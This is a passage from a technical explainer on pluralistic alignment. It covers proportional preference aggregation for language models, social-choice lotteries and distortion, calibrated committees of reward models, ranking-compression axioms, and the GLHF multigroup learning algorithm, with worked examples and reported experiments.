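Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 trials, they drew 100,000 comparisons and used them to produce a policy for recommending films. They measured its win rate, or how often people prefer its recommendation to a film chosen at random.

At β = 0, the win rate was 0.599 and the proportionality level was 0.487. Raising β increased the win rate to 0.778 and reduced the level to 0. Standard RLHF and Nash learning had win rates of 0.778 and 0.771, both with a level of 0. The 20 limits averaged 0.189, so they add up to about 3.8 and guarantee a level of only 0.26, while the actual level at β = 0 was almost twice as high.

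RLHF has a higher win rate than the proportional policy. A film's win rate is its Borda score, which RLHF maximises, so apart from errors in the data, no policy could score higher. The proportional policy scores lower because it also serves people whose favourites have less general appeal.

A group gained an average of 6.1 percentage points from false reports under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. Under the new method with β = 1, it gained less than 0.1 points.

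Developers cannot check every possible response from a language model to find the one that does best against a given response. Kim and colleagues therefore train the model in two steps. It first learns to pick out this strongest opponent for each response, which gives an estimate of u. It then learns a policy that matches the probabilities calculated from these estimates. The training takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than direct preference optimization (DPO).

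Three experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The first asked for a favourite colour in ten ways, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated people. The other two used 52,000 general prompts and simulated populations split 80% to 20%. In one, the two groups disagreed over whether answers should suit primary-school pupils or PhD students. In the other, they disagreed over whether answers should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4.1 wrote the responses for each group and later classified the tuned model's output. Each cell in the table gives the win rate against the model before tuning, followed by the proportionality level.

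| Test | β = 0 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62%, 0.088 | 69%, 0.024 | 70%, 0.018 | 84%, 0.0003 | 86%, 0.0000 |
| Expertise | 76%, 0.143 | 76%, 0.142 | 76%, 0.139 | 76%, 0.127 | 77%, 0.132 |
| Style | 84%, 0.501 | 84%, 0.420 | 84%, 0.364 | 85%, 0.364 | 85%, 0.379 |

In the colour results, the measured level fell by almost three quarters when β rose from 0 to 0.0001. That increase changes the ratio between any two target probabilities by at most 0.01%, so most of the fall must have a cause other than β. Kim and colleagues nevertheless take the results as confirmation that β controls the trade-off.

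The tuned models also fell well short of their targets. With ten colours, the guarantee at β = 0 is at least 0.2, but the measured level was 0.088. With two groups, the two limits add up to 1, so the policy should match the population exactly, but in the expertise test one of the groups got only 14% of its share, about the same as under DPO. Sampling errors, the drift penalty and mistakes in classifying responses could all have contributed. The researchers describe the results as initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models remains an open problem. The film test supports the theory much better than the language-model tests do.

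### Compromises that everyone would prefer

A random dictatorship uses only people's first choices. In the running example, suppose a person's favourite answer is worth 3 points to them, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0.

| Group | Random dictatorship | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Young urban | 2.0 | 2 |
| Old rural | 1.4 | 3 |
| Old urban | 1.6 | 2 |
| Young rural | 1.3 | 2 |

Young urban people do equally well under both policies, and everyone else is better off if the model always answers B. If young urban people liked B slightly more, everyone would prefer a model that always answers B to one that answers in proportion to the population. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule must sometimes produce a lottery that everyone would exchange for another, unless the rule always follows the same person.

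The loss can be much larger. It can be measured by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a rule achieves. According to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), the worst-case distortion of a random dictatorship grows as m^(3/2) for m options in the classical model. It can still grow in proportion to m when people's rankings are random but tend to put higher-utility options first.

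*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) proposes two rules that keep the proportional division of power but allow compromise. In one of them, the Nash Lottery, people rate the options, and the rule gives each option a probability so as to maximize the sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected rating. Because of the logarithm, taking the last bit of satisfaction from a small group lowers the sum more than giving the same amount to an already content group raises it.

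In the running example, suppose people rate their favourite answer 1, their second choice s and everything else 0. If s is 0, the Nash Lottery assigns the answers probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, as a random dictatorship does. If s is at least 0.4, it always chooses B. How much the rule compromises depends on the strength of people's preferences, which pairwise comparisons don't measure directly.

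The other rule, MaxParC, lets people agree to a compromise on condition that enough others do too. Someone who rates B at 50 approves of B if fewer than 50% of people do not. The rule works out which options each person approves of, draws one person at random, and chooses the most widely approved option among those that person approves of. If everyone gives B a positive rating, B is certain to win. If young urban people refuse to accept B and everyone else rates it above 40, A wins 40% of the time and B 60%. A group that refuses to compromise keeps its share of the probability but cannot block the others.

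Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for the least-preferred option to 100% for the favourite. Average satisfaction was about 57% for a random dictatorship, 61% for both new rules and 67% for most of the majority-based methods. A majority of the simulated voters typically preferred the results of the majority-based methods.

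Kim and colleagues' method also gives B more than its proportional share, but only because comparisons don't show whether an answer is a common favourite or a common second choice. They leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

### One user, one draw

The model's answers match the population's proportions only over many conversations. The next table shows what users would get if each asked once and their preferences were split in the same proportions as the population's in the running example.

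| Policy | Favourite | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 30% | 27% | 23% | 20% |
| Kim and colleagues, β = 0 | 30% | 37% | 18% | 15% |
| Always B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The proportional policies give no more users their favourite answer than always answering B, because the draw doesn't depend on who is asking. They change whose favourites come up, and they give some users their last choice. The first column is the same in all three rows by coincidence, but the same problem arises with only two answers. Brandt calculates that if two thirds of people prefer one answer, majority rule satisfies two thirds of people, while a proportional lottery satisfies 5/9 on average.

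Heitzig and Simmons defend lotteries as fair on average over many decisions. They note that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds runs the household, but that tossing coins for everyday decisions is more reasonable because the results even out. A language model answers so many questions that its answers overall can be close to proportional. But the results even out for an individual only over repeated questions, so someone who asks one important question about raising a child gains little from knowing that other parents received different advice.

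Even if a lottery over answers does little for each user, the overall mix can matter to people who never see their favourite answer. If a model answers millions of questions about immigration, always giving the same answer could push public opinion towards it, while a proportional mix would keep minority views in circulation.

### Questions that should not go to a lottery

Brandt argues that whether a lottery is acceptable depends on the application. Choosing a restaurant or background music at random seems natural, while choosing a political leader that way would be controversial. How often the decision comes up and how much randomness the rule involves also matter.

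By these standards, a language model could reasonably recommend films in proportion to people's tastes. On questions of fact, however, the developers should try to find the correct answer. If 10% of annotators hold a false belief about a medicine, proportionality would require the model to repeat it in 10% of its answers.

Lotteries are also hard to justify when similar people are entitled to the same treatment. Two tenants with identical problems should not get opposite advice on whether to take their landlord to court just because the model drew different answers. The developers could draw one answer and give it to everyone, but then most groups would get nothing on that question.

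Finally, users can repeat a question until they get the answer they want. This is harmless for a film recommendation, but it makes even a small share of dangerous answers a serious problem. If 1% of annotators favour a dangerous answer and the policy gives it 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers therefore have to exclude unacceptable answers before they divide the probability among the rest. They cannot use a proportional rule to identify which answers are unacceptable.

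## A small committee of reward models

Another way to preserve disagreement is to train a committee of reward functions so that, for every pair of responses, the share of the committee that prefers each response matches the share of people who do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls this property pairwise calibration. The developer needs only the votes on each pair, not the voters' identities or groups.

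For k functions with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1, the committee's support for y over z is

Q(y, z) = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(z)]

The bracket counts as 1 if function j scores y higher and 0 otherwise, so the size of the lead doesn't matter. If P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y, the calibration error is

error = E[(Q(y, z) − P(y, z))²]

The average is over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the starting model. An error of 0.01 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

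In the running example, ten equally weighted functions can match all six comparisons exactly, with four holding the young urban ranking, three the old rural, two the old urban and one the young rural. Five equally weighted functions cannot, because their support for a response is always a multiple of 20%, while one comparison splits 50–50 and two split 90–10. The best they can do is to miss those three by 10 points each, for an error of 0.005. Two quite different committees achieve this:

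| Ranking | Share of population | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (young urban) | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, D, A (old rural) | 30% | 2 | 1 |
| C, B, A, D (old urban) | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| D, B, A, C (young rural) | 10% | 0 | 1 |

The two committees have the same calibration error, even though one leaves out young rural people and the other gives them twice their share. Unequal weights avoid the rounding, since four functions weighted 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% match every comparison. Three functions cannot match every comparison, whatever their weights, because they can divide the weight in only three ways, one function against the other two, and the example has four different splits.

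### How large the committee has to be

For one prompt with m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 weighted reward functions are always enough to match the share of people who prefer each response in every pair, so seven are enough for four responses. But finding these functions is NP-hard, even for a developer who knows every share exactly, because an efficient method would also show whether any population could produce a given table of shares. For example, no population can have 90% of people prefer X to Y, 90% prefer Y to Z and 90% prefer Z to X, because each person can hold at most two of these preferences. An efficient test for every table would also provide an efficient way to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences on a given list, which is a known NP-hard problem.

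Showing that a good approximation exists is much easier. If we draw k people at random and have each function represent one person's preferences, the committee acts as a poll of k people on any pair. Its variance is P(1 − P)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected error is therefore also at most 1/(4k), and at least one possible draw has an error no larger than this average. A committee of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, can thus achieve an error of at most ε. An error of 0.01 needs at most 25 functions and an error of 0.0025 at most 100, regardless of the number of people, prompts and responses.

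The proof assumes that some reward function can reproduce each person's preferences, which may be false for models built on fixed features. It also doesn't give developers a way to find the committee, because they never observe anyone's complete preferences.

A committee can have a small calibration error and still ignore a small group. If it omits a group with share w of the population and represents everyone else perfectly, it is off by at most w on each comparison, so its calibration error is at most w². A committee with an error of 0.01 could therefore ignore a tenth of the population. For a group of 1%, w² is 0.0001, and the theorem guarantees an error that small only for committees of at least 2,500 functions.

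### Removing extreme members

A calibrated committee may include a function whose views almost nobody shares. The paper gives each function a disagreement score, which is the chance that the function and a random person order a random pair differently. In a committee with error ε, a function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest possible score plus (β + 1)√ε. For any β of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and the developer can remove them while keeping the error below

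(√ε + 1/(β − 1))²

The proof takes the function closest to the committee's overall vote. That function's average disagreement with the members equals its disagreement with the overall vote, so members much further away can hold only a limited share of the weight. The developer can find those members by comparing each function with the whole committee, without collecting more votes.

The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. If even the best function disagrees with people 16% of the time, β must be below about 6 for any function to count as an outlier, and the theorem cannot then limit the outliers' weight to less than about 19%.

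An ordinary minority can also have a high disagreement score. In the running example, the young rural ranking scores 58%, compared with 32% to 38% for the other three groups' rankings and 28% for the best possible ranking. With β = 2 and a perfectly calibrated committee, the threshold is 57%, so the only outlier is the member that represents young rural people.

### Training one member at a time

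Searching for all the functions and weights at once takes too much computation, so the researchers build the committee in stages:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of votes for each response, instead of only which response won.
2. Subtract the committee's support for each response from the annotators' support. The difference is the residual.
3. Train a new reward model on the residuals, leaving the earlier models unchanged. It minimizes the average of (residual − σ(r(y) − r(z)))², where σ is a smooth substitute for a vote of 0 or 1.
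4. Choose new weights for all the members to minimize the error, and repeat from step 2 until the error on held-out data stops falling.

If the data include each pair in both orders, the best value of σ is ½ plus the residual. The new model therefore favours responses that the committee supports too little. The next table shows the first three stages in the running example, assuming that each response has its own score and all pairs are equally common.

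| Stage | Ranking added | Weights, in order of training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, A, D | 100% | 0.105 |
| 2 | D, A, C, B | 72%, 28% | 0.025 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 55%, 20%, 25% | 0.011 |

The second member's ranking is the exact reverse of the first's, because a single function gives full support to one side of each comparison and so leaves every residual in the opposite direction. This ranking puts B last, but everyone in the population ranks B first or second, so nobody holds it. The method reduces the error quickly, but its members need not resemble any actual group.

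Real data contain only a few votes on each pair, and the resulting noise raises the measured error of every committee, even a perfect one. With n votes per pair, the increase is the average of P(1 − P)/n, or 0.0625 for evenly split pairs with four votes each. It is the same for all committees, so it doesn't change which one is best.

The paper proves that, apart from this constant, the measured error approaches the true error as the number of comparisons grows. Larger committees and richer families of reward functions require more data. The bound is too loose to use for planning. With four members, ten features and 263,256 comparisons, it guarantees only that the gap is below about 0.4, with 95% confidence. By comparison, predicting an even split on every pair never gives an error above 0.25.

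### Results on four datasets

The researchers trained eight-member committees from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on each of four datasets. The "annotators" in one dataset, PersonalLLM, are reward models, so results on that dataset do not measure how well a committee represents people.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | at least 0.137 |
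| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | at least 0.058 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | at least 0.068 |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | at least 0.026 |

The baseline is an ideal single function that always ranks the majority's choice higher. If a share p of annotators is in the majority, its error on that pair is (1 − p)². The last column squares the average minority share, which gives a lower limit for the average error. On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough to beat the baseline in every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six.

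Two functions with exactly opposite rankings and equal weights could beat this baseline without containing any information about people's preferences. They predict an even split on every pair, for an error of (p − ½)². The baseline's error exceeds theirs by ¾ − p, so they do better whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is on MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

A single reward model would compare better with the committee if developers read its score differences as predicted shares. In the running example, Bradley–Terry scores read this way have an error of 0.011, the same as the three-member committee. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains one model to state the share of people who would prefer a response. It proves that, under a squared-error reward, the best such model reports the true share, provided that it can give a separate number for each comparison. Developers therefore don't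 need a committee to predict disagreement. A committee's advantage is that each member ranks all the responses consistently, so developers can tune a policy to that member.

The members also have to differ in ways that matter to users. The researchers had each member rank 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts and found that the rankings were distinct, though they differed least on Reddit TL;DR. But when the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members all chose cautious, neutral answers that differed mainly in tone and emphasis. The researchers picked this prompt as an illustration, but it suggests that members can rank responses differently without offering users opposing opinions.

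### Three ways to use the members

A system with one policy tuned to each committee member can show several answers, merge them, match a policy to the user, or draw a policy at random. Matching policies to users requires someone to work out which preferences each member represents, because the training data contain no group labels. Drawing policies at random in proportion to the members' weights suits creative work and recommendations.

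The last table for the running example shows the answers that random draws would produce if each policy always gave the answer its reward function scores highest. Policies nearly do this when the drift penalty is weak.

| Committee | Error | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members trained in stages | 0.011 | 25% | 55% | 0% | 20% |
| Five members, without young rural | 0.005 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
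| Five members, with young rural | 0.005 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten members, matching the intersections | 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Ten members, with other rankings | 0 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The committee in the bottom row copies the population from the previous section in which 60% of people like B best. It matches every comparison, but no member puts C or D first, so old urban and young rural people never see their favourites. If we credit each answer to the groups that like it best, urban people get 40% of the answers instead of 60%. Further training cannot correct this, because the error is already zero and pooled comparisons do not identify people's favourites, as with the proportional policy.

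Recording which answers came from the same person would help. In the running example, 10% of people prefer D to both A and B, but no member of the bottom committee does. The totals for each question are the same in both cases, but pairing each person's answers reveals the difference. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of annotator types for some models with linear rewards, under mild conditions.

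### Compressing many rankings into a few

Suppose the developer has everyone's complete ranking and only needs to choose a small committee. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to reduce n rankings to k equally weighted ones. They propose three axioms, each of which applies to every whole number t from 1 to k:

- Positional proportionality: if at least t · n/k people put a response in their top ℓ places, at least t of the chosen rankings do too.
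- Pairwise proportionality: if at least t · n/k people prefer y to z, at least t of the chosen rankings put y above z.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions: if at least t · n/k people have the same set of responses at the top, in any order, at least t of the chosen rankings have that set at the top.

Solid coalitions can correspond to overlapping groups. In the running example, all old people rank B and C in their top two, and all urban people rank A, B and C in their top three. To satisfy the axiom, a committee of five must include at least two rankings with B and C at the top and at least three with D last. The bottom committee in the previous table violates the axiom, because 20% of people put C first, so two of its ten members should too.

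The axiom does not guarantee young rural people a member in a committee of five, because their share comes to half a member, which rounds down to zero. Both five-member committees described earlier satisfy all three axioms, so the axioms do not determine whether this intersection gets a member.

Positional proportionality is always possible. The proof fills a table with one column for each chosen ranking and one row for each place, entering every response often enough in the upper rows. It then rearranges the entries within each row so that every column contains each response once. Hall's marriage theorem, a result about when complete matchings exist, guarantees that such a rearrangement exists.

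Proportionality for solid coalitions is always possible too. A ranking is a path that starts with an empty set and adds one response at a time. If each of the n people sends k/n units of flow along their path, the flow through any set of responses is at least k/n times the number of people who rank that set on top. By a standard theorem, there is also a whole-number flow that meets each of these minimums, rounded down, and its k paths are the chosen rankings. Overlapping coalitions therefore cannot cause the kind of conflict that made seat totals for party, district and gender miss their targets.

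Pairwise proportionality can fail whenever k is at least 2 and n is at least k + 2. One counterexample reduces four rankings of 24 responses to two. The responses form four rings of six, and the required preferences in each ring make a cycle. Three of the six preferences are unanimous, so both chosen rankings must respect them. Each of the other three is held by two of the four people, so at least one chosen ranking must respect it. Further unanimous preferences connect the rings so that any ranking respecting them violates all three divided preferences in at least one ring. The other chosen ranking would then have to respect that ring's entire cycle, which no ranking can do.

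This is consistent with the theorem that small committees can have small calibration errors, because calibration error is an average over all pairs, while the axiom sets a minimum for each pair. Failures may also be rare in small cases, since a computer search found that two rankings could always represent four people when there were at most seven responses.

The guarantee holds again if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when responses lie on one scale, such as from lenient to strict, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Someone who prefers a lenient response to a moderate one must then prefer the moderate one to a strict one, and this regularity prevents the conflicts in the counterexample. Halpern and colleagues prove that one set of single-peaked rankings can satisfy all three axioms at once.

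Preferences are single-crossing if people can be arranged in a line so that, for every pair of responses, everyone who prefers one is on the same side of everyone who prefers the other. The developer can then choose people at regular intervals along the line and use their rankings. Each side of each comparison gets at least its proportional share of these rankings, rounded down. Solid coalitions do too, because their members are next to each other in the line.

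The running example fits neither a single scale of options nor a single line of people. On a single scale, only the two options at the ends can be anyone's last choice, but A, C and D each come last for somebody. Only young urban people prefer A to B, only old urban people prefer C to B, and only young rural people prefer D to B, so all three groups would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Populations divided by several attributes may often lack a single scale or line, but the axioms can still hold without one, as they do for the five-member committees.

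A representative committee may need rankings that nobody holds. The paper gives an example with four people and six responses in which no pair of their own rankings satisfies any of the three axioms. To use the results in training, developers would also need to infer complete rankings from a few comparisons and find reward functions that produce the chosen rankings.

### Whether a committee is one model

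A committee of reward functions can share most of one network. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a common network feeds several small output layers, each with its own score, and an annotator's reward function is a weighted sum of those scores. The committee still avoids the limits on a single reward function because its members can rank responses differently. For example, three members can represent a majority cycle, which no single set of scores can do.

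The limits on a single policy still apply if the system draws a member at random for each answer. The probability of answer y to prompt x is then

π(y|x) = α₁π₁(y|x) + … + α_kπ_k(y|x)

This is itself a policy, and one language model could learn to imitate it. A user who asks once still gets one sampled response, whether the system stores ten models or one.

Drawing one member for a whole conversation gives more consistent answers than drawing again for each answer. With the ten-member committee that matches the intersections, if the system redrew each time, someone who asks three related questions would get all three answers from the same viewpoint only 10% of the time. A single model could also learn to give answers consistent with its earlier ones.

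If users choose which member answers them, they no longer share one lottery, and the committee works as several models even if its members share a network. The paper argues for a small committee partly because it limits this kind of personalization, which can create echo chambers, and partly because training time grows with each member. But a small committee may have no member that represents users in a small intersection of groups, and those users would have to choose among other people's views.

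## One policy that adapts to each user's overlapping groups

A policy that has information about each user can give A to young urban people and B to old rural people, so the groups no longer have to share one lottery. But a young rural user belongs to two groups that may need different answers. The developers also have to use comparisons to learn what each group needs, and comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

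### Equal votes and unequal stakes

Suppose a prompt has a short answer and a long one. Half the users value the short answer at 1 and the long one at 0. The other half value the long answer at 0.2 and the short one at 0. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the result is a tie. But always giving the short answer yields an average utility of 0.5, choosing between them by coin toss yields 0.3, and always giving the long answer yields 0.1.

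The distortion (the best achievable average utility divided by the average achieved) is therefore 1.67 for the coin toss and 5 for the long answer. A method that uses only the tied vote cannot guarantee a distortion below 1.67, because the vote would also be tied if the supporters of the long answer cared more instead.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the problem is smaller when people's choices are noisy. They assume that each user has their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities u between 0 and 1:

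P(the user prefers y to z) = σ(β · (u(y) − u(z)))

Here β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 4.6, users who value one answer at 1 and the other at 0 choose the one they prefer 99% of the time, but users whose utilities differ by only 0.2 do so 71% of the time. The short answer now gets 64% of the votes, which correctly suggests that its supporters care more.

The votes still understate the difference in stakes, because a stake five times as large moves a user's choices only 2.3 times as far from an even split (49 percentage points instead of 21). If about 30% of users were in the group that cares a lot, the vote would be tied again, even though the short answer would still be worth more than twice as much on average.

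### The best guarantee for one shared lottery

The same idea gives a limit on every method. Suppose a minority values one special response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values all the other responses equally and only slightly. If the groups have the right sizes, every comparison is tied, and a method can find the special response only by guessing. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that, when there are many responses and each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

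F(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This factor is close to 1 when β is small, 2.34 at β = 4.6, and about β/2 when β is large. If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle look for patterns in each person's answers, so the proof covers only methods that rarely choose a response that loses a majority vote against every other response.

Nash learning, which aims for a maximal lottery, achieves exactly this factor. The proof replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines, the tangent at zero and the line to the curve's value at a stake of 1. Let W be average utility and let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. For any two lotteries π and q,

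(chance that people prefer π's response to q's) − ½ ≤ β · (¼ · W(π) − ℓ · W(q))

The Nash policy does not lose on average to any lottery within the drift limit, including the one with the highest welfare. If π is the Nash policy and q is that highest-welfare lottery, the left side is at least zero, so W(q)/W(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals F(β). This bound holds for any starting model, drift limit and way of choosing the pairs.

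The guarantees for RLHF are weaker. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a drift limit, its distortion is at most F(β)², or 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning.

RLHF can do much worse with a drift limit. Suppose 96% of users value a popular answer at 1, a modest one at 0.22 and a niche one at 0, while the other 4% value the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. If almost all comparisons are against the popular answer, at β = 4.6 the niche answer wins 4.9% of them and the modest one 4.6%, so the niche answer gets the higher score. Suppose also that the starting model almost never gives the popular answer, and the drift limit prevents this from changing much. RLHF then chooses the niche answer, although the modest one is worth five times as much on average and 70% of users would prefer it in a direct comparison. In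 such examples, the loss grows exponentially with β.

A later analysis makes this result less worrying. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model gives. For a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, they find that distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β times a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. If the compared responses come from the starting model, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers who reuse comparisons of another model's responses may not meet this condition.

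### Conflicting answers for one user

Even the best of these guarantees covers only the population's average utility, which can hide how individual groups fare. Suppose people in the running example value their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at 2/3, their third at 1/3 and their last at 0. The table compares three policies with the best fixed lottery for each group, which here always gives a single answer. The numbers are distortions, so lower is better.

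| Group | Best fixed answer | Random dictatorship | Always B | A for young urban people, B for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | B | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Young | A | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| Old | B | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Urban | A | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| Rural | B | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Always giving B is the best shared lottery for the population, but young people and urban people would each do better with A. The policy in the last column serves every group at least as well as that group's best fixed answer. Distortion can fall below 1 because the policy gives different answers to different members of a group, which a fixed lottery cannot do.

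If the groups didn't overlap, developers could find such a policy by running Nash learning separately on each group. Here, one learner for each group would recommend A to the young, B to the old, A to urban people and B to rural people. Young rural and old urban users would get conflicting recommendations. A separate learner for each intersection would avoid the conflict, but K groups could require up to 2^K learners.

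### Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback

Brodkey and colleagues instead learn one policy from all the comparisons with an algorithm called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It keeps a lottery, called a specialist, and a weight for each group. At the start, all the specialists equal the starting model's lottery and all the weights are 1/K. Each round then has five steps:

1. A user arrives, and the algorithm observes which groups they belong to. It averages those groups' specialists, giving more influence to specialists with larger weights and faster learning rates. The result is the current lottery for this user.
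2. It chooses two responses for the user to compare. In active sampling, it draws one from the current lottery and the other at random from the remaining responses. In passive sampling, all pairs are equally likely.
3. It gives the winner a positive score proportional to the loser's probability in the current lottery, and the loser a negative score proportional to the winner's probability. Both scores are divided by the chance of asking about this pair, so that frequently asked pairs do not count too much.
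4. It updates the weights of the user's groups. If a specialist's average score is s and its learning rate is α, its weight is multiplied by 1 + αs.
5. It updates those specialists. Each response's probability is multiplied by the exponential of a learning rate times the response's score, and the algorithm rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a specialist has moved too far from the starting model, the algorithm brings it back to the drift limit.

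The learning rates fall as a group accumulates scores. When they fall, the updates also pull the group's weight and specialist slightly back towards their initial values. After the last round, GLHF averages the policies from all the rounds. It does not need β, the group sizes or anyone's utilities as inputs.

Suppose a young rural person is the first user and prefers B to A. With active sampling, B scores 0.5 and A scores −0.5. Without a drift limit, the young and rural specialists both raise B from 25% to 39% and lower A from 25% to 14%. The old and urban specialists don't change.

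Later, the young specialist might choose A 80% of the time and B 10%, while the rural specialist does the reverse. If they have equal influence, a young rural user gets each answer 45% of the time. If this user also prefers B to A, B again scores 0.5 and A scores −0.5, so the rural specialist averages 0.35 and the young specialist averages −0.35. At a learning rate of 0.1, the rural weight rises by 3.5% and the young weight falls by 3.5%.

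A policy could do badly for a group in two ways. First, the group's specialist might be better than the mixture its members receive. But the mixture's average score is always zero, so step 4 leaves the total weight unchanged. If a specialist kept beating the mixture, its weight would eventually have to exceed that total, which is impossible. Second, some fixed lottery might be better than the specialist, but step 5 keeps moving the specialist towards responses that win. The proof adds up these two shortfalls.

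GLHF is a form of multigroup learning, where the goal is a single predictor that does about as well on each of several overlapping groups as the best predictor for that group alone. One established technique uses "sleeping experts", which take part only when someone from their group arrives. Group Robust Preference Optimization, an earlier method, instead minimizes the largest training loss of any group. Brodkey and colleagues point out that this can leave a group whose loss is not the largest far from its own best result.

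### A guarantee for every named group

With high probability, GLHF ensures that no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than a small margin (wins minus losses) among the members of any named group. For a group with share p of the population, after T comparisons of m responses, this margin is at most

ε = 8 · √(RH/(Tp)) + 8 · RH/(Tp)

R is m − 1 for active sampling and m(m − 1)/2 for passive sampling. H grows with the drift limit and with the logarithm of the number of groups, but hardly at all with T.

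The size of the smallest group therefore matters much more than the number of groups. The next table shows how many comparisons the theorem requires to keep every margin within 10 percentage points, for four responses with active sampling, no drift limit and 95% confidence.

| Named groups | Smallest group | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Young, old, urban and rural | 40% | 485,000 |
| The same four and their four intersections | 10% | 2.2 million |
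| 1,000 groups | 10% | 4.1 million |

Increasing the number of groups from 8 to 1,000 less than doubles the requirement, while reducing the smallest group from 40% to 10% multiplies it by about four. These figures are for one prompt and are sufficient rather than necessary, but they show how far the guarantee is from covering a language model's many possible responses.

If choices follow individual Bradley–Terry models, the straight-line argument above turns this margin into a welfare guarantee for each group k:

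W_k(π) ≥ W_k* / F(β) − 2ε/β

W_k* is the group's average utility under its own best fixed lottery. As the number of comparisons grows, every group's distortion bound approaches F(β), the best possible guarantee for the population as a whole. At β = 4.6, each group gets at least 43% of its W_k*, apart from sampling error. Noisier choices bring F(β) closer to 1 but increase the sampling error, so more comparisons are needed. No algorithm can improve on F(β) in the worst case, when group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

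Groups are more useful when their members agree. A group's residual is the average utility its members would get from their individual favourites, minus W_k*. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, the group loses at most F(β) − 1 times its residual. If everyone in a group has the same favourite and the drift limit allows the policy to give it every time, the residual is zero and the distortion bound approaches 1.

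In the running example, rural people's favourites are worth 1 on average and B is worth 0.92, so their residual is 0.08. At β = 4.6, the bound on their distortion falls from 2.34 to 1.14. The bound is 1.26 for young people and also for old people, but 1.62 for urban people, who disagree more.

### Coffee ratings and simulated readers

The researchers first tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, converted to utilities between 0 and 1. They used data from 375 people to help choose the groups and data from the other 3,369 for training and testing. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The training data contained one simulated comparison per person, which the higher-rated coffee always won.

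In the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. As each persona, it rated six answers, two of them wrong, to the question of why the sky is blue. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,664 simulated readers. They used 167 of these readers to choose the groups and the other 1,497 for training and testing.

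The researchers recorded the worst-off group's distortion in each test run, then averaged it over the runs. Pooled GLHF is the same algorithm with everyone in a single group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Pooled GLHF | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In both studies, GLHF with groups did clearly better than the two methods that learned one lottery for everyone. The results were similar with noisy choices (β = 4), at 1.09 against 1.27 for coffee and 1.06 against 1.32 for the answers.

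But in the coffee study, serving a coffee at random was also better for the worst-off group than either shared lottery. Learning what the population liked had left people with different tastes worse off. When the researchers loosened the drift limit, Nash learning became better for the population but worse for older people, women and people with less expertise. GLHF's worst-group distortion, by contrast, fell from 1.11 to 1.07.

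The researchers chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, so the benefit for typical groups may be smaller. The size of a distortion also depends on treating the lowest rating as zero utility. Choices in the studies always followed ratings, which makes F(β) infinite, so the studies did not test the theoretical guarantee. They involved only a few fixed options. The researchers did not compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership, such as fitting a separate lottery for every intersection of groups.

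### When to learn each intersection separately

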